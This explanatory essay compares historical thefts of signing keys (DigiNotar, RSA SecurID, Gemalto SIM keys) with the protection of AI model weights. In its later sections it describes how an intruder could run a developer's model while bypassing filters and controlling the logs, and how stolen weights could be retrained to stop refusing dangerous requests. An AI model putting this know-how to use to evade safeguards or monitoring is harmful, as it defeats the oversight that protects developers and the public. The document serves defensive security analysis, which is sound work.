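# What thefts of cryptographic master keys teach about protecting AI model weights

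## Signing keys, model weights and the comparison between them

A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder produce digital signatures, which anyone can check without knowing the number. Browsers use these signatures to tell a bank's website from an imitation, operating systems use them to tell a genuine update from malware, and cloud companies use them to decide which mailboxes a user may open. A few signing keys certify very large numbers of others, and states have repeatedly stolen or misused them.

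Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set during training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and the developer stores the weights in one or more files on its servers. When a company sells access to a model without publishing it, those files contain most of what the company paid for in training.

Signing keys have a longer history than model weights. Their owners have spent decades building special devices and procedures to protect them, and have seen those protections fail, so their experience is a natural source of ideas for guarding weights. How much of it applies depends on what each secret is and what a thief gains by copying it.

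### Signatures, certificates and root keys

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods still in wide use, uses only a few lines of arithmetic. In a toy version, the owner of a website publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, as a public key and keeps a third number, 7, secret. To sign a message, the owner first runs it through a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a short number and makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same result. Suppose the result is 5. The owner raises 5 to the secret power 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the public power 3, which gives 2,744, and divide by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the message's hash. If someone has altered the message, its hash will no longer be 5 and the check will fail.

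At this size the secret is easy to find, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and compute the 7 from those factors. Real RSA keys use a number of at least 2,048 bits (about 617 decimal digits), which no published method can factor in practice. In the December 2025 draft of its *Recommendation for Key Management*, NIST, the US standards agency, states the general rule that knowing the public half of a key pair does not allow anyone to determine the secret half.

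That rule is an assumption about mathematics, and there is some reason to doubt it. NIST expects future quantum computers to break RSA and the other older public-key methods. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Breaking a key this way differs from stealing it because the attacker never needs access to the owner's machines.

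A signature proves that the holder of some key signed something, but not whose key it was. A certificate identifies the key's owner. When a visitor opens a small shop's website, for example, the shop's server sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature makes browsers and operating systems accept a certificate. An impostor could copy the certificate, which is public, so the server also signs fresh data to prove that it holds the matching secret signing key.

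The browser still has to decide whether to trust the CA, which it does by checking a chain of certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, publishes the details of its chain. If the shop's certificate was signed with the Let's Encrypt key named YR1, the browser checks the signature with YR1's public key. Let's Encrypt signed YR1's certificate with the key of Root YR, and Root YR's certificate with the key of ISRG Root X1. The chain ends there because the browser already has X1's public key in its built-in list. X1 is a root key, trusted because the makers of browsers and operating systems chose to include it rather than because a higher key signed it. Let's Encrypt generated X1 in June 2015 and keeps its root keys offline, using intermediates such as YR1 for daily signing. A thief would have very little to steal, since a CA is, in Let's Encrypt's description, best thought of as "a key and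 a name".

Anyone who performs such a check before granting trust is a relying party. Here the relying party is the browser, and its maker sets the rules for the check. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop accepting CA keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate chain still includes such a key will see a full-page warning.

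A thief who copies YR1's signing key can sign a certificate that ties the shop's web address, or a bank's, to a public key the thief has chosen. The signature will be mathematically valid when the browser checks it. A certificate signed with a real CA's key but without the CA's permission is called a rogue certificate. NIST points out that a thief with a CA's key can also forge the CA's lists of withdrawn certificates. Google has had to protect Chrome and Android users from this kind of danger after a security researcher reported that the keys of eight intermediate CAs, all belonging to the company eMudhra, had been compromised.

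Cloud companies use the same arithmetic for logins. After a user enters a password, the company's identity system issues an access token, a signed string that its other services accept as proof of the login. Anyone who holds the signing key can create tokens for any user the key covers, without their password.

### Signing keys, shared secrets and decryption keys

The NIST draft sorts cryptographic keys into 29 types. Most of the distinctions matter only to engineers, but the differences between signing keys, secrets shared by two parties, and decryption keys matter a great deal when one is stolen.

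A signing key has one rightful holder. A thief who gets it can sign false statements that look genuine. The theft also makes true statements doubtful, because people who rely on the signatures can no longer tell which ones the owner made. Older signatures may keep some value if other evidence shows they were made before the theft. In NIST's example, a message arrives on day 1 and the key is compromised on day 15. A recipient who has kept the message safe since day 1 can still have confidence in it.

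With a shared secret, both parties hold the same number. For example, a fob that displays login codes computes each code from a secret number inside it, and the login server computes the same code from its own copy. An attacker can therefore steal the secret from the fob, the server, or a manufacturer that kept a copy, and then do whatever either party could do. An outsider cannot tell from a valid code which holder of the number produced it, whereas a valid signature points to a single key holder, at least until someone steals the key.

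Decryption keys differ from signing keys mainly in that a thief can use them on old material as well as new, whereas a forger with a signing key must get a new falsehood accepted. NIST warns that disclosure of an encryption key exposes everything encrypted under it, past or future. A spy agency that has recorded encrypted traffic for years can read the archive as soon as it obtains the key, and replacing the key protects only later traffic. NIST therefore advises limiting how long a key stays in use and how much data it covers. Some systems generate a new key for every exchange and discard it afterwards.

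"They stole the keys" can mean that the thieves can now impersonate a company, or that they can read messages its customers sent five years ago. Some keys allow both kinds of misuse. A single shared key can both encrypt and decrypt, so its thief can read old messages and also insert false ones.

### What weights are and what a copy is good for

A language model splits text into words or parts of words, called text tokens. It turns each text token into a list of numbers, multiplies these lists by large tables of other numbers, repeats the process through many layers, and ends with a probability for every text token that could come next. The entries in the tables are the weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, so that the predictions improve. A single weight means very little on its own.

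The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation whose team interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. Someone who steals the weights can skip nearly all of the data, computing power and know-how that a competitor would need to rebuild such a model.

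A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture specifies how many layers there are and how the tables of weights fit together. RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer could memorise it and many employees need to know it. A thief might even infer it from the structure of the stolen file. As for computing power, RAND estimated in 2024 that running the models of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand text tokens, or well under a cent per thousand words. But running a large model still takes a good deal of specialised hardware, so a lone hacker with a laptop would be badly placed to do it, unlike a state or a large company.

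A thief who has the weights and the hardware to run them can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, give it any request, and train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The developer's filters and account bans don't affect the thief, because they apply only to people who use the developer's service. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible".

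None of this applies to models whose developers have published the weights. Anyone can download those weights, so guarding one copy achieves nothing, and RAND leaves such models out. AI companies also have other things worth stealing, such as algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training cheaper. In a later study of these insights, RAND observes that they are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers. Weights are more like keys in this respect than most trade secrets are, because they are a definite object that a company can lock away.

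### The analogy and its four tests

Signing keys and model weights are alike in that both are compact digital assets, and a thief who copies either one gets the whole asset without causing the owner any visible loss.

Model weights are compact only compared with what went into them, or in the sense that they would fit on a few disks. The 2,048-bit number at the heart of YR1's key takes up 256 bytes, while frontier weights run to terabytes, and a single terabyte is about four billion times as large as that number. RAND notes that attackers have recovered keys through side channels, which are faint leaks such as a chip's electrical emissions, and that many specialists think the full weights are too big to escape that way. But keys also help protect the weights. Developers store weights in encrypted form, so an attacker might use a side channel to get the decryption key and then take the file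 by another route. RAND also counts stolen CA keys among the tools that could help an intruder reach the weights.

The comparison is more accurate about invisible copying, since copying a file leaves the original in place. In 2023 a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of senior American officials, and a customer, the State Department, noticed something odd. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) records that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

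Someone who steals a signing key gains authority, while someone who steals model weights gains the model's abilities. According to the Board, a stolen key lets the thief grant itself access to any system or information within the key's domain.

The Board, a panel that the US government set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, called signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" for a cloud provider. In the same year as the Board's statement, RAND wrote that a thief of weights would have direct access to "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". The shared phrase is weak evidence that keys and weights are comparable. The Board was writing about cloud companies, security people call many things crown jewels, and the image fits neither secret well, because a thief can copy keys or weights while the owner still has the originals. RAND's technical advice is better evidence.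 For defence against the most capable states, it recommends developing devices for AI models based on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which CAs and banks keep their keys.

Whether a protection for keys also works for weights depends on whether the two behave alike at the stage of a theft where the protection acts. The four questions below are in the order of a theft, from when the intruder arrives to when the owner tries to repair the damage.

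- Can an attacker use the secret without taking it? Signing keys and weights both spend their time in service, the one producing signatures and the other producing answers. An intruder who can send requests to the machine may have no need to carry anything away.
- Can the owner confine the secret, so that it does its work inside a container and never leaves it? For keys this is the purpose of the hardware security module. For weights it would mean running the whole model behind such a barrier, at a speed that customers will put up with.
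- Does misuse show after a theft? The thief has to put the copy to work somewhere. What matters is whether that work leaves traces, and whether they turn up in front of somebody with a reason to look.
- Can the owner reverse the theft? Nobody can reach into a thief's computer and be sure of deleting every copy of a key or of a model. The owner may nevertheless be able to make the copy worthless, and then it matters how quickly, at what cost to honest users, and with whose cooperation.

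## Misuse of a key without theft: the DigiNotar breach of 2011

A thief who copies a signing key can sign anything, anywhere, until relying parties stop accepting the key. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to the device that holds the key never sees the key itself, but can have the device sign things for as long as the connection lasts. Those signatures are as valid as any the owner requested, because the device does the same arithmetic for both.

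Hardware security modules (HSMs) are built to stop attackers from copying keys, but they protect much less against misuse of those keys. An HSM signs what the computers connected to it send, and a request from a hijacked computer looks the same as a legitimate one.

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, ran into this problem in the summer of 2011. The company had started in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, "qualified" certificates for signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, is the fullest account of the breach and draws on disk images of 265 DigiNotar systems.

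### From the web servers to the signing software

DigiNotar's CA servers and their HSM stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a double set of doors. Their network segment, Secure-net, was one of 24 and could not be reached directly from the internet. The firewall between the segments had 156 rules, many of them exceptions.

The intruder broke in on 17 June through two public web servers running an outdated version of the website software DotNetNuke that had known security holes. A settings file on one server contained the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed the connection. The intruder then built tunnels from the office network that disguised remote-control traffic as ordinary secure web traffic. The tunnels reached Secure-net on 1 July, and the intruder could now see the desktops of the CA servers and click through their menus as an employee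 would.

Prins (2011) explained in his interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, that every CA server belonged to the same Windows domain, so a single administrator's stolen name and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough to find by trying combinations.

It still took the intruder nine days to get the system to issue a certificate. The servers held traces of failed signing attempts, a crash of the signing software in the early hours of a Saturday, and a home-made script with a boastful message. On 10 July at 13:05, one server issued a certificate for *.google.com, covering every address ending in google.com. By midnight that server had issued 85 rogue certificates and a second server had issued 198. The second server issued 124 more on 18 July and another 124 on the morning of 20 July, the day after DigiNotar discovered the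 break-in. DigiNotar said the last batch duplicated the one before and that it had already taken steps to prevent those certificates from getting out.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates, which they treat as a minimum. They recognised the certificates by their outlandish names, so one made for an ordinary Dutch law firm would not have stood out. The 531 carried only 53 different names, among them Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and the Tor anonymity network. Of these certificates, 187 imitated the names of other companies' root certificates, but none of the rogue certificates that the team recovered had the setting that allows a certificate to be used to issue others.

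### Keys left active in the HSM

As far as anyone knows, the intruder did all this without obtaining any of the keys. DigiNotar kept its keys in an HSM that would release them only in encrypted form. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN, but after that the CA software could use the key on its own.

Normally, two people had to approve a customer's request before an employee sent it to a CA server, which then signed it automatically. Because all the human checks came before the server, an intruder who controlled it bypassed them and needed only an active key to sign certificates.

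DigiNotar had kept no record of when its smartcards were in the HSM, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues used certificate revocation lists to infer which keys had been active. A CA regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and it can sign the list only while its key is active. The logs of six of the eight CA servers showed that such lists were generated automatically for 62 separate CAs that DigiNotar ran for itself, its customers and its own tests. Some of these CAs' keys had evidently been active around the clock so that the lists could be signed automatically, and this gave the intruder the opportunity to sign fraudulent certificates.

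The intruder also controlled the CCV server, which handled certificates for card payments in shops, and had installed a password cracker on it. But DigiNotar reported that the CCV smartcard had been in a vault for the whole period, and the server's log showed no activity. CCV was the only CA that the investigators felt able to clear. That conclusion depends on DigiNotar's word and on a log that the intruder could have edited. If it is right, keeping the card in a vault prevented misuse of the key, which the hand scanner, the firewall and the HSM had failed to do for other keys.

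The intruder also seems to have taken an interest in the HSM itself. On one server, the files that Windows uses to communicate with the HSM had timestamps from the night of 2 July. Their contents matched the manufacturer's originals, but the intruder could have altered the files and then restored them. The HSM's own logs might have settled the matter. The manufacturer advised customers to send these logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar left them on the device, which erased them whenever someone switched it off. The conclusion that no key left the HSM is therefore an inference from how the device works and from the fact that the intruder had no need to extract one.

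DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee later complained in court that the interim report gave an unfair picture by leaving out the HSMs. The district court (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013) replied that DigiNotar had used them incorrectly, which had made it possible to bypass their protection.

### Logs on the compromised servers

The CA software wrote its logs to servers that the intruder controlled. On the server for qualified and government certificates, logging stopped at 2:13 on the night of 2 July and resumed eight hours later. Another server's log has a gap of six and a half hours after the first large batch of rogue certificates. Someone had also deleted database records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that investigators could treat a suspicious log entry as a hint of what had happened but could infer nothing from the absence of such entries. They noted that an intruder could leave no trace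 by saving a copy of the logs and database, issuing some certificates, and then restoring the copy.

To withdraw a certificate, a CA needs its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs recorded names and no serial numbers. According to Prins, the company withdrew 128 certificates on 19 July, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. The total, 332, matches the number of rogue certificates that the final investigation found in the databases. DigiNotar had withdrawn the ones it could see, but another 199 were missing from its records, including the one that somebody would use against Google's users in August. That certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file. The team also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the server for qualified and government certificates. Some of the 236 may have come from software errors.

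The breach also cast doubt on older certificates. The CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. A certificate dated 2009 might therefore have been forged in July 2011, and a browser could not have detected the forgery. The investigators could not vouch for any certificate that the affected CAs had issued.

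The Rotterdam District Court thought that a secure central log, on a machine separate from production, would have prevented this uncertainty. It also held that the regulator could act without proof that the intruder had forged a qualified certificate, because the servers were compromised and DigiNotar could not rule out a forgery.

### How the interception came to light

DigiNotar discovered the break-in through a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had been broken, and when it was working again on 19 July, it found certificates that no customer had ordered. The company hired a security firm and revoked the certificates it had found, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. DigiNotar's parent company, Vasco, later said that an external audit had concluded at the time that all the fraudulent certificates were revoked, according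 to a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Fraudulent SSL Cert for Google Revoked*.

The large-scale interception began on 4 August, eleven days after the last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network. People in Iran who tried to reach Google were connected to an impostor's machine, which their browsers accepted as Google because of the rogue certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into numerical ones, though they could not confirm it. The impostor could read e-mail and collect passwords. The impostor could also collect login cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and use them to open the victim's mailbox later.

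Many browsers check with the CA that a certificate is still good, and these checks indicate the scale of the misuse. DigiNotar's server received 654,313 such queries about the Google certificate, from 298,140 internet addresses, and returned "good" each time. The standard prescribed that response for any serial number the CA had not withdrawn, including numbers it had no record of. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran (the interim report had put the share above 99%), and most of the others that the team sampled belonged to services that hide users' locations. The number of victims could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, since households and offices share addresses, some people use several, and old browsers did not send these queries.

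DigiNotar's own server thus held evidence of the attack throughout August. The queries came to roughly 25,000 a day, against a normal load of about 300,000, so someone glancing at total traffic might have missed them. DigiNotar would have caught them at once by comparing them with the list of certificates it knew it had issued. Fox-IT recommended that CAs make this comparison, and from 1 September it had DigiNotar's server treat every unknown serial number as withdrawn.

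An extra check in Google's browser exposed the attack. Besides verifying the usual chain of signatures, Chrome tested whether a certificate for a Google site came from a source that Google had approved in advance. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site. DigiNotar withdrew the certificate the next evening, after 25 days of heavy use. The check worked because Google, whose site was being impersonated, also made the browser. Other site owners had no comparable way to learn that a stranger held a certificate in their name, because the public certificate logs now used for this did not yet exist.

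It is less clear who was behind the attack. The intruder's script contained a phrase also found after a break-in at another CA, Comodo, in March 2011, and the intruder once connected for a few seconds from an undisguised Iranian IP address. *DigiNotar (2011)*, an overview by De Tomas Colatin, names an independent Iranian hacker called "Comodohacker", who presented the attack as revenge on the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. That motive is hard to reconcile with the interception of Iranians' email. The first queries about the Google certificate came from an address that had also connected to a hacked DigiNotar web server, which links the interception to the break-in but does not show whether the Iranian state ordered either.

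### The audits and the collapse

DigiNotar had passed its audits. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that the company's management system met two European standards for CAs. The certificate was valid for three years, subject to a yearly check, and the latest audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Yet Rechtbank Rotterdam found that DigiNotar had violated one of those standards by putting all its CA servers in a single Windows domain, which meant that access was no longer limited to the people who needed it for their work.

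It is not publicly known why the auditor approved such a network. In a Mozilla mailing list discussion started by Schultze (2011), *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, one participant listed three possibilities: a company might be able to pass an honest audit despite major flaws, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or the auditor might have done poor work. Nobody on the list had the full audit report, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Audit reports also guarantee less than readers tend to assume. In an earlier report on DigiNotar, signed for PricewaterhouseCoopers, de Bruijn (2008) warned that later changes to systems could undermine its conclusions.

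The Dutch government had relied almost entirely on these audits. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, found that auditors did a full examination only once every three years and never arrived unannounced. Some audits covered mainly management procedures while others also covered the technology, and the overseers paid little attention to the difference. The telecoms regulator had not yet asked for the March report when the scandal broke.

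In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla announced that its software would stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, because the company had kept silent for six weeks and the extent of the breach was unknown. On 3 September the Dutch government also withdrew its trust and took over the running of the company. The government did not know how many DigiNotar certificates its agencies used or what for, and it persuaded Microsoft to delay an update for the Netherlands by a week. On 14 September the regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates. About 4,200 of these were in circulation, according to Frantzen's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (2011). Notaries and bailiffs, who needed theirs to register deeds, went to court to keep them valid until replacements arrived, but lost. On 20 September, 23 days after the post on the Google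 forum, a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

### An intruder inside an AI company

An AI developer is open to the same kind of misuse. Its servers keep the weights loaded to answer customers' prompts, much as DigiNotar's HSM kept keys active for the revocation lists. An intruder who takes over a machine that is allowed to send prompts can run the model on the developer's hardware, at the developer's expense, and doesn't have to move terabytes of data out unnoticed. If the developer's filters and account checks run on the machines that face customers, an intruder who enters behind those machines can bypass them, as DigiNotar's intruder bypassed its two-person approval. If the intruder also controls the machine that stores the records of prompts and answers, the developer may never learn what the model did.

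Expelling the intruder ends their use of the model, which is a large advantage over a theft, where the thief keeps a copy. Expulsion also helps an AI developer more than it helped DigiNotar. The Google certificate took only a moment to sign and was valid until July 2013, so the intruder no longer needed access when the interception began. An intruder also keeps any answers a model has given, and the developer cannot revoke them as a CA can revoke a certificate. But each answer deals with only one request, so an intruder who wants help with a new problem has to get back in, unless they have already collected enough answers to train a passable imitation of the model.

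The parallel with model weights is weakest on whether an intruder who can use a secret can also take it. DigiNotar's intruder had full administrator rights on the CA servers but still did not get the keys, because they were kept in a separate device. A server that runs a model normally has the weights in its own memory. Someone with the same rights there could use the model and begin copying it in the same session, and the main obstacle would be the time needed to get such a large file out unnoticed. Locking the means of activation in a vault seems to have saved the CCV key, but a developer cannot do that while the model is serving customers.

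## Secrets kept in bulk by a manufacturer: RSA SecurID seeds and Gemalto SIM keys

DigiNotar could keep its signing keys in one room because a signing key has a single rightful holder. But the secret in a login fob must also be on the server that checks its codes, and a phone's SIM card shares a secret with the mobile network. The manufacturer, which makes fobs or SIM cards by the million, usually puts the secret in both places. An intruder who breaks into the manufacturer may therefore get every customer's secrets, instead of only those on one customer's server.

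State hackers attacked two such manufacturers within about a year of each other. In 2010, British and American agencies, which were collecting SIM keys in bulk, broke into the network of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards. In March 2011, Chinese hackers broke into RSA, an American security company, and stole the secret seeds for its SecurID login fobs.

### How a fob and a server agree on a code

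A SecurID fob displays a code, usually of six digits, that changes every 30 to 60 seconds. (RSA shares its name with the signature method, but the fobs work differently.) *The RSA SecurID Problem* (Bellovin, 2011) described the mechanism the day after RSA announced the theft. The fob contains a clock and a secret number, its seed, and generates each code by running the seed and the current time through a hash function.

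Suppose an employee called Jones carries fob number 5021, which shows 318204 at 9:41. To log in from home, Jones types a username, a PIN and that code. The employer's server looks up Jones in one database to find the fob number, then looks up 5021 in another to find the seed. It does the same calculation as the fob for 9:41, also gets 318204, checks the PIN and lets Jones in. The code expires after about a minute, so someone who read it over Jones's shoulder would have little time to use it.

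A thief with RSA's list of serial numbers and seeds can compute the code on any fob at any time. But the list doesn't show that fob 5021 belongs to Jones or what Jones's PIN is. Jones's employer holds that information.

The thief can get them from Jones instead. Malware that records what Jones types will capture the username, the PIN and a code, along with the time. The thief then computes the code that each stolen seed would have produced at that minute. Six digits allow a million codes, so about 40 of 40 million seeds would match. A second recorded code would almost certainly leave only one. From then on the thief can log in as Jones at any time, which the recorded codes alone would not have allowed.

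Bellovin also asked how the seeds get into both the fob and the server, and whether anyone keeps a copy. A manufacturer could compute each seed from the fob's serial number and one master secret, but then a thief who stole the master secret could compute the seeds too. It could instead choose the seeds at random, but would then have to keep a list of them until the customer received them. It might be tempted to keep the list after that, because a customer who loses its copy can't log anyone in. Bellovin thought these risks too obvious for a company like RSA to have missed, and suspected flaws in the administrative software instead.

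### The theft from the seed warehouse

RSA had kept the list. Ten years after the breach, when their non-disclosure agreements had expired, several former executives described it in WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. The seeds were on a single server, which the company called the seed warehouse, in the part of the network used to manufacture the fobs. Executives said an "air gap" protected this part, meaning none of its computers was connected to any machine that touched the internet.

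Todd Leetham, an analyst on RSA's incident response team, told WIRED that one server on the internet-connected side was an exception. It could reach the warehouse through a firewall that allowed no other connections, and every 15 minutes it fetched a batch of seeds. RSA encrypted the batch, wrote it to a CD and sent it to the customer who had bought the fobs. The customer needed the seeds to set up its login server. RSA also kept them in the warehouse in case the customer's CD or server failed.

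The break-in started with an e-mail headed "2011 Recruitment plan". Only four employees received it, an RSA executive said at a conference (Rashid, 2011, *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*). One of them, in Australia, opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash for which no fix existed and installed Poison Ivy, a common remote-control program. A researcher at the security firm F-Secure pointed out that a more recent version of Windows or Microsoft Office would have stopped it. Wanner (2011), summarizing RSA's first public account in *RSA/EMC*, also found very little in the attack particularly sophisticated.

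The intruders showed more skill once they were inside. They took usernames and passwords from the Australian computer's memory, used them to log into other machines, and repeated this until they reached administrators' accounts and a server with the login details of hundreds of users. On 8 March, five days after the malicious file arrived, a systems administrator noticed a login to a server from a computer that the user didn't normally use. Bill Duane, a senior engineer, thought the administrator was worrying about nothing, but the administrator insisted.

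Within days RSA's team was only a minute or two behind the intruders, shutting down systems and accounts as the intruders reached them, but RSA still lost the seeds. In the logs, Leetham saw thousands of requests to the warehouse every second. The intruders kept this up for nine hours, in which the normal schedule would have produced 36 connections. They sent the requests through the only machine that the firewall allowed to connect to the warehouse, and collected the seeds on three hacked servers. The firewall evidently didn't limit how much that machine could take.

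The intruders then sent the seeds to a hacked server at Rackspace, a hosting company. The logs contained the intruders' password for the server, so Leetham logged in, found the file and typed the command to delete it, but the thieves had removed it seconds earlier. Later that night Duane and a colleague unplugged cables around the data centre, hoping at least to protect the records that showed which customer had which seeds.

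The stolen seeds took up little storage. Bellovin had seen descriptions of SecurID that put the seed at 128 bits. At that length, the seeds of 40 million fobs total 640 megabytes, which would fit on one of the CDs that RSA sent to its customers.

### Lockheed Martin and the replacement of the fobs

RSA announced the breach on 17 March in an open letter from its chairman, Art Coviello, which its parent company EMC (2011) filed with the US securities regulator. Coviello wrote that the attackers had extracted information related to SecurID. He said he was confident that it did not enable "a successful direct attack" on customers, though it might weaken SecurID "as part of a broader attack". This wording is consistent with a theft of seeds without the customers' databases, but neither the letter nor the notice that RSA sent to customers mentioned seeds. The notice recommended strong PINs, careful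 help desks and up-to-date software. EMC told investors that it expected no material effect on its results.

RSA did more by telephone. Nearly 90 employees spent weeks calling customers one by one and advising them, among other things, to add a PIN or make it longer. That was sensible advice, because the PIN was most of the protection left to anyone whose seed had leaked. EMC's chief executive had suggested early on that RSA replace every fob, more than 40 million in all. But RSA had nowhere near that many in stock, and the breach had forced it to stop making new ones. The shortage may help explain why RSA didn't offer customers replacements until June.

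By then intruders had broken into Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the US government. On 6 June, about two weeks after the attack, Coviello confirmed that they had used information stolen from RSA. His letter offered new fobs to companies with "concentrated user bases" and intellectual property to protect, but he told *The Wall Street Journal* that RSA would replace fobs for virtually every customer. Bobby Kuzma, a security consultant, told eWEEK that RSA had known from the start what it had lost and should have replaced the fobs at once. Four customers had called his firm that morning to ask for a different system.

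Lockheed replaced 45,000 fobs, reset every user's password and added a step to its remote login, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated the cost of a replacement at $1.30, including shipping and support, or about $52 million for 40 million fobs. EMC's finance chief said in July that the company had spent $66 million on replacing fobs and monitoring customers' transactions, Infosecurity Magazine reported. These sums exclude the time customers spent handing out new fobs and the weeks when some of them relied on fobs that a thief could imitate.

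How much the thieves achieved with the seeds is still disputed. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of Congress that October, Coviello (2011) said he knew of only one later attack that had reportedly involved the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. Alexander (2012), the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the Senate that the theft had led to attacks on at least one American defence contractor by intruders with forged credentials. News reports named two more contractors, L-3 and Northrop Grumman, but it never became clear how far the intruders got there. Ten years after the theft, Coviello told WIRED that he did not think the Lockheed attack had anything to do with RSA, which contradicts his letter of June 2011. He and three former colleagues argued that nobody had ever confirmed that the thieves had a complete, readable list of seeds.

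A source at Lockheed told WIRED that the company had watched in real time as the intruders entered SecurID codes, and had checked that the employees concerned still had their fobs. After Lockheed gave those employees new fobs, the intruders kept trying codes from the old ones. They were almost certainly computing the codes from the seeds. But Lockheed's own login server held the same seeds, so the codes alone don't show which copy leaked. The timing strongly suggests that it was RSA's, as does RSA's confirmation of the link despite strong commercial reasons not to confirm it.

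If so, the intruders stole from RSA to reach its customers. According to the leading theory, as F-Secure described it, a state wanted military secrets from contractors that used SecurID, could not get past the fobs, and so stole from the company that made them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China* reports that Alexander blamed China. Investigators have since reported a link between RSA's intruders and the group that used Microsoft's stolen key in 2023.

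### What a SIM key protects

A SIM card also holds a shared secret. The manufacturer burns a key called Ki onto the chip and gives a copy to the mobile operator. When the phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The SIM combines this number with Ki to compute a reply, which proves that it holds the right key, and a temporary key, which encrypts the call. The network can compute both from its own copy of Ki.

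The network sends the random number over the air unencrypted, so anyone who records it along with the call, and who has Ki, can compute the temporary key and listen. The method is passive because the spy doesn't have to log in anywhere or transmit anything, and an antenna on an embassy roof is enough. Without Ki, a spy can get around the stronger encryption of newer networks by jamming them, pushing nearby phones onto an older network and luring them to a fake mobile mast, but those signals can reveal the operation.

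SecurID's codes expire, so a thief with the seeds has to enter a current code on the customer's login server. A thief with Ki can also decrypt old recordings of phone traffic, as with other decryption keys. Phone networks use temporary keys, but these don't protect the recordings because Ki is enough to recompute them.

### How GCHQ collected keys on their way to the operators

In February 2015 the news website The Intercept (2015) published documents about SIM keys from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The most informative is *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), an internal report by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ had noticed that the keys were easiest to take in transit. With each shipment of SIM cards, an operator needs a file listing each card's key (Ki) and its IMSI, the number that identifies the subscriber. Companies often sent these files by e-mail or ordinary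 file transfer, with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none.

To find key files, an analyst searched GCHQ's large existing store of intercepted internet traffic for the words "IMSI" and "Ki" close together and read through the results. The report describes an attempt to automate this. Between the end of December 2009 and late March 2010, GCHQ ran its program on six successive fortnights of traffic. The first fortnight yielded 7,802 keys. The last yielded about 85,000, nearly all from one Somali operator that was not on GCHQ's list of interests, and GCHQ passed them to the NSA. The Register (2015) put the total at more than 106,000.

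The automated search was rather crude. In a test on one Afghan operator's traffic, it missed most of the messages that an analyst had found by hand, often because they did not contain the word "IMSI". GCHQ also had richer sources, including batches of keys from partner agencies and methods of generating keys. According to the report, a few keys could often serve as a starting point for computing much larger batches. Some suppliers had apparently derived their keys by a formula instead of choosing them at random. Bellovin described a similar danger for SecurID a year later.

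GCHQ also counted how often different companies' e-mail addresses appeared alongside the keys. It had mainly targeted SIM suppliers and mobile operators. Suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 appearances, operators for 603, and makers of network equipment, such as Huawei and Ericsson, for 743. GCHQ thought the suppliers might be using strong encryption more often than the others. A manufacturer could therefore encrypt its files properly and still have its customers' keys stolen if an operator e-mailed the list to the company that ran the operator's network equipment.

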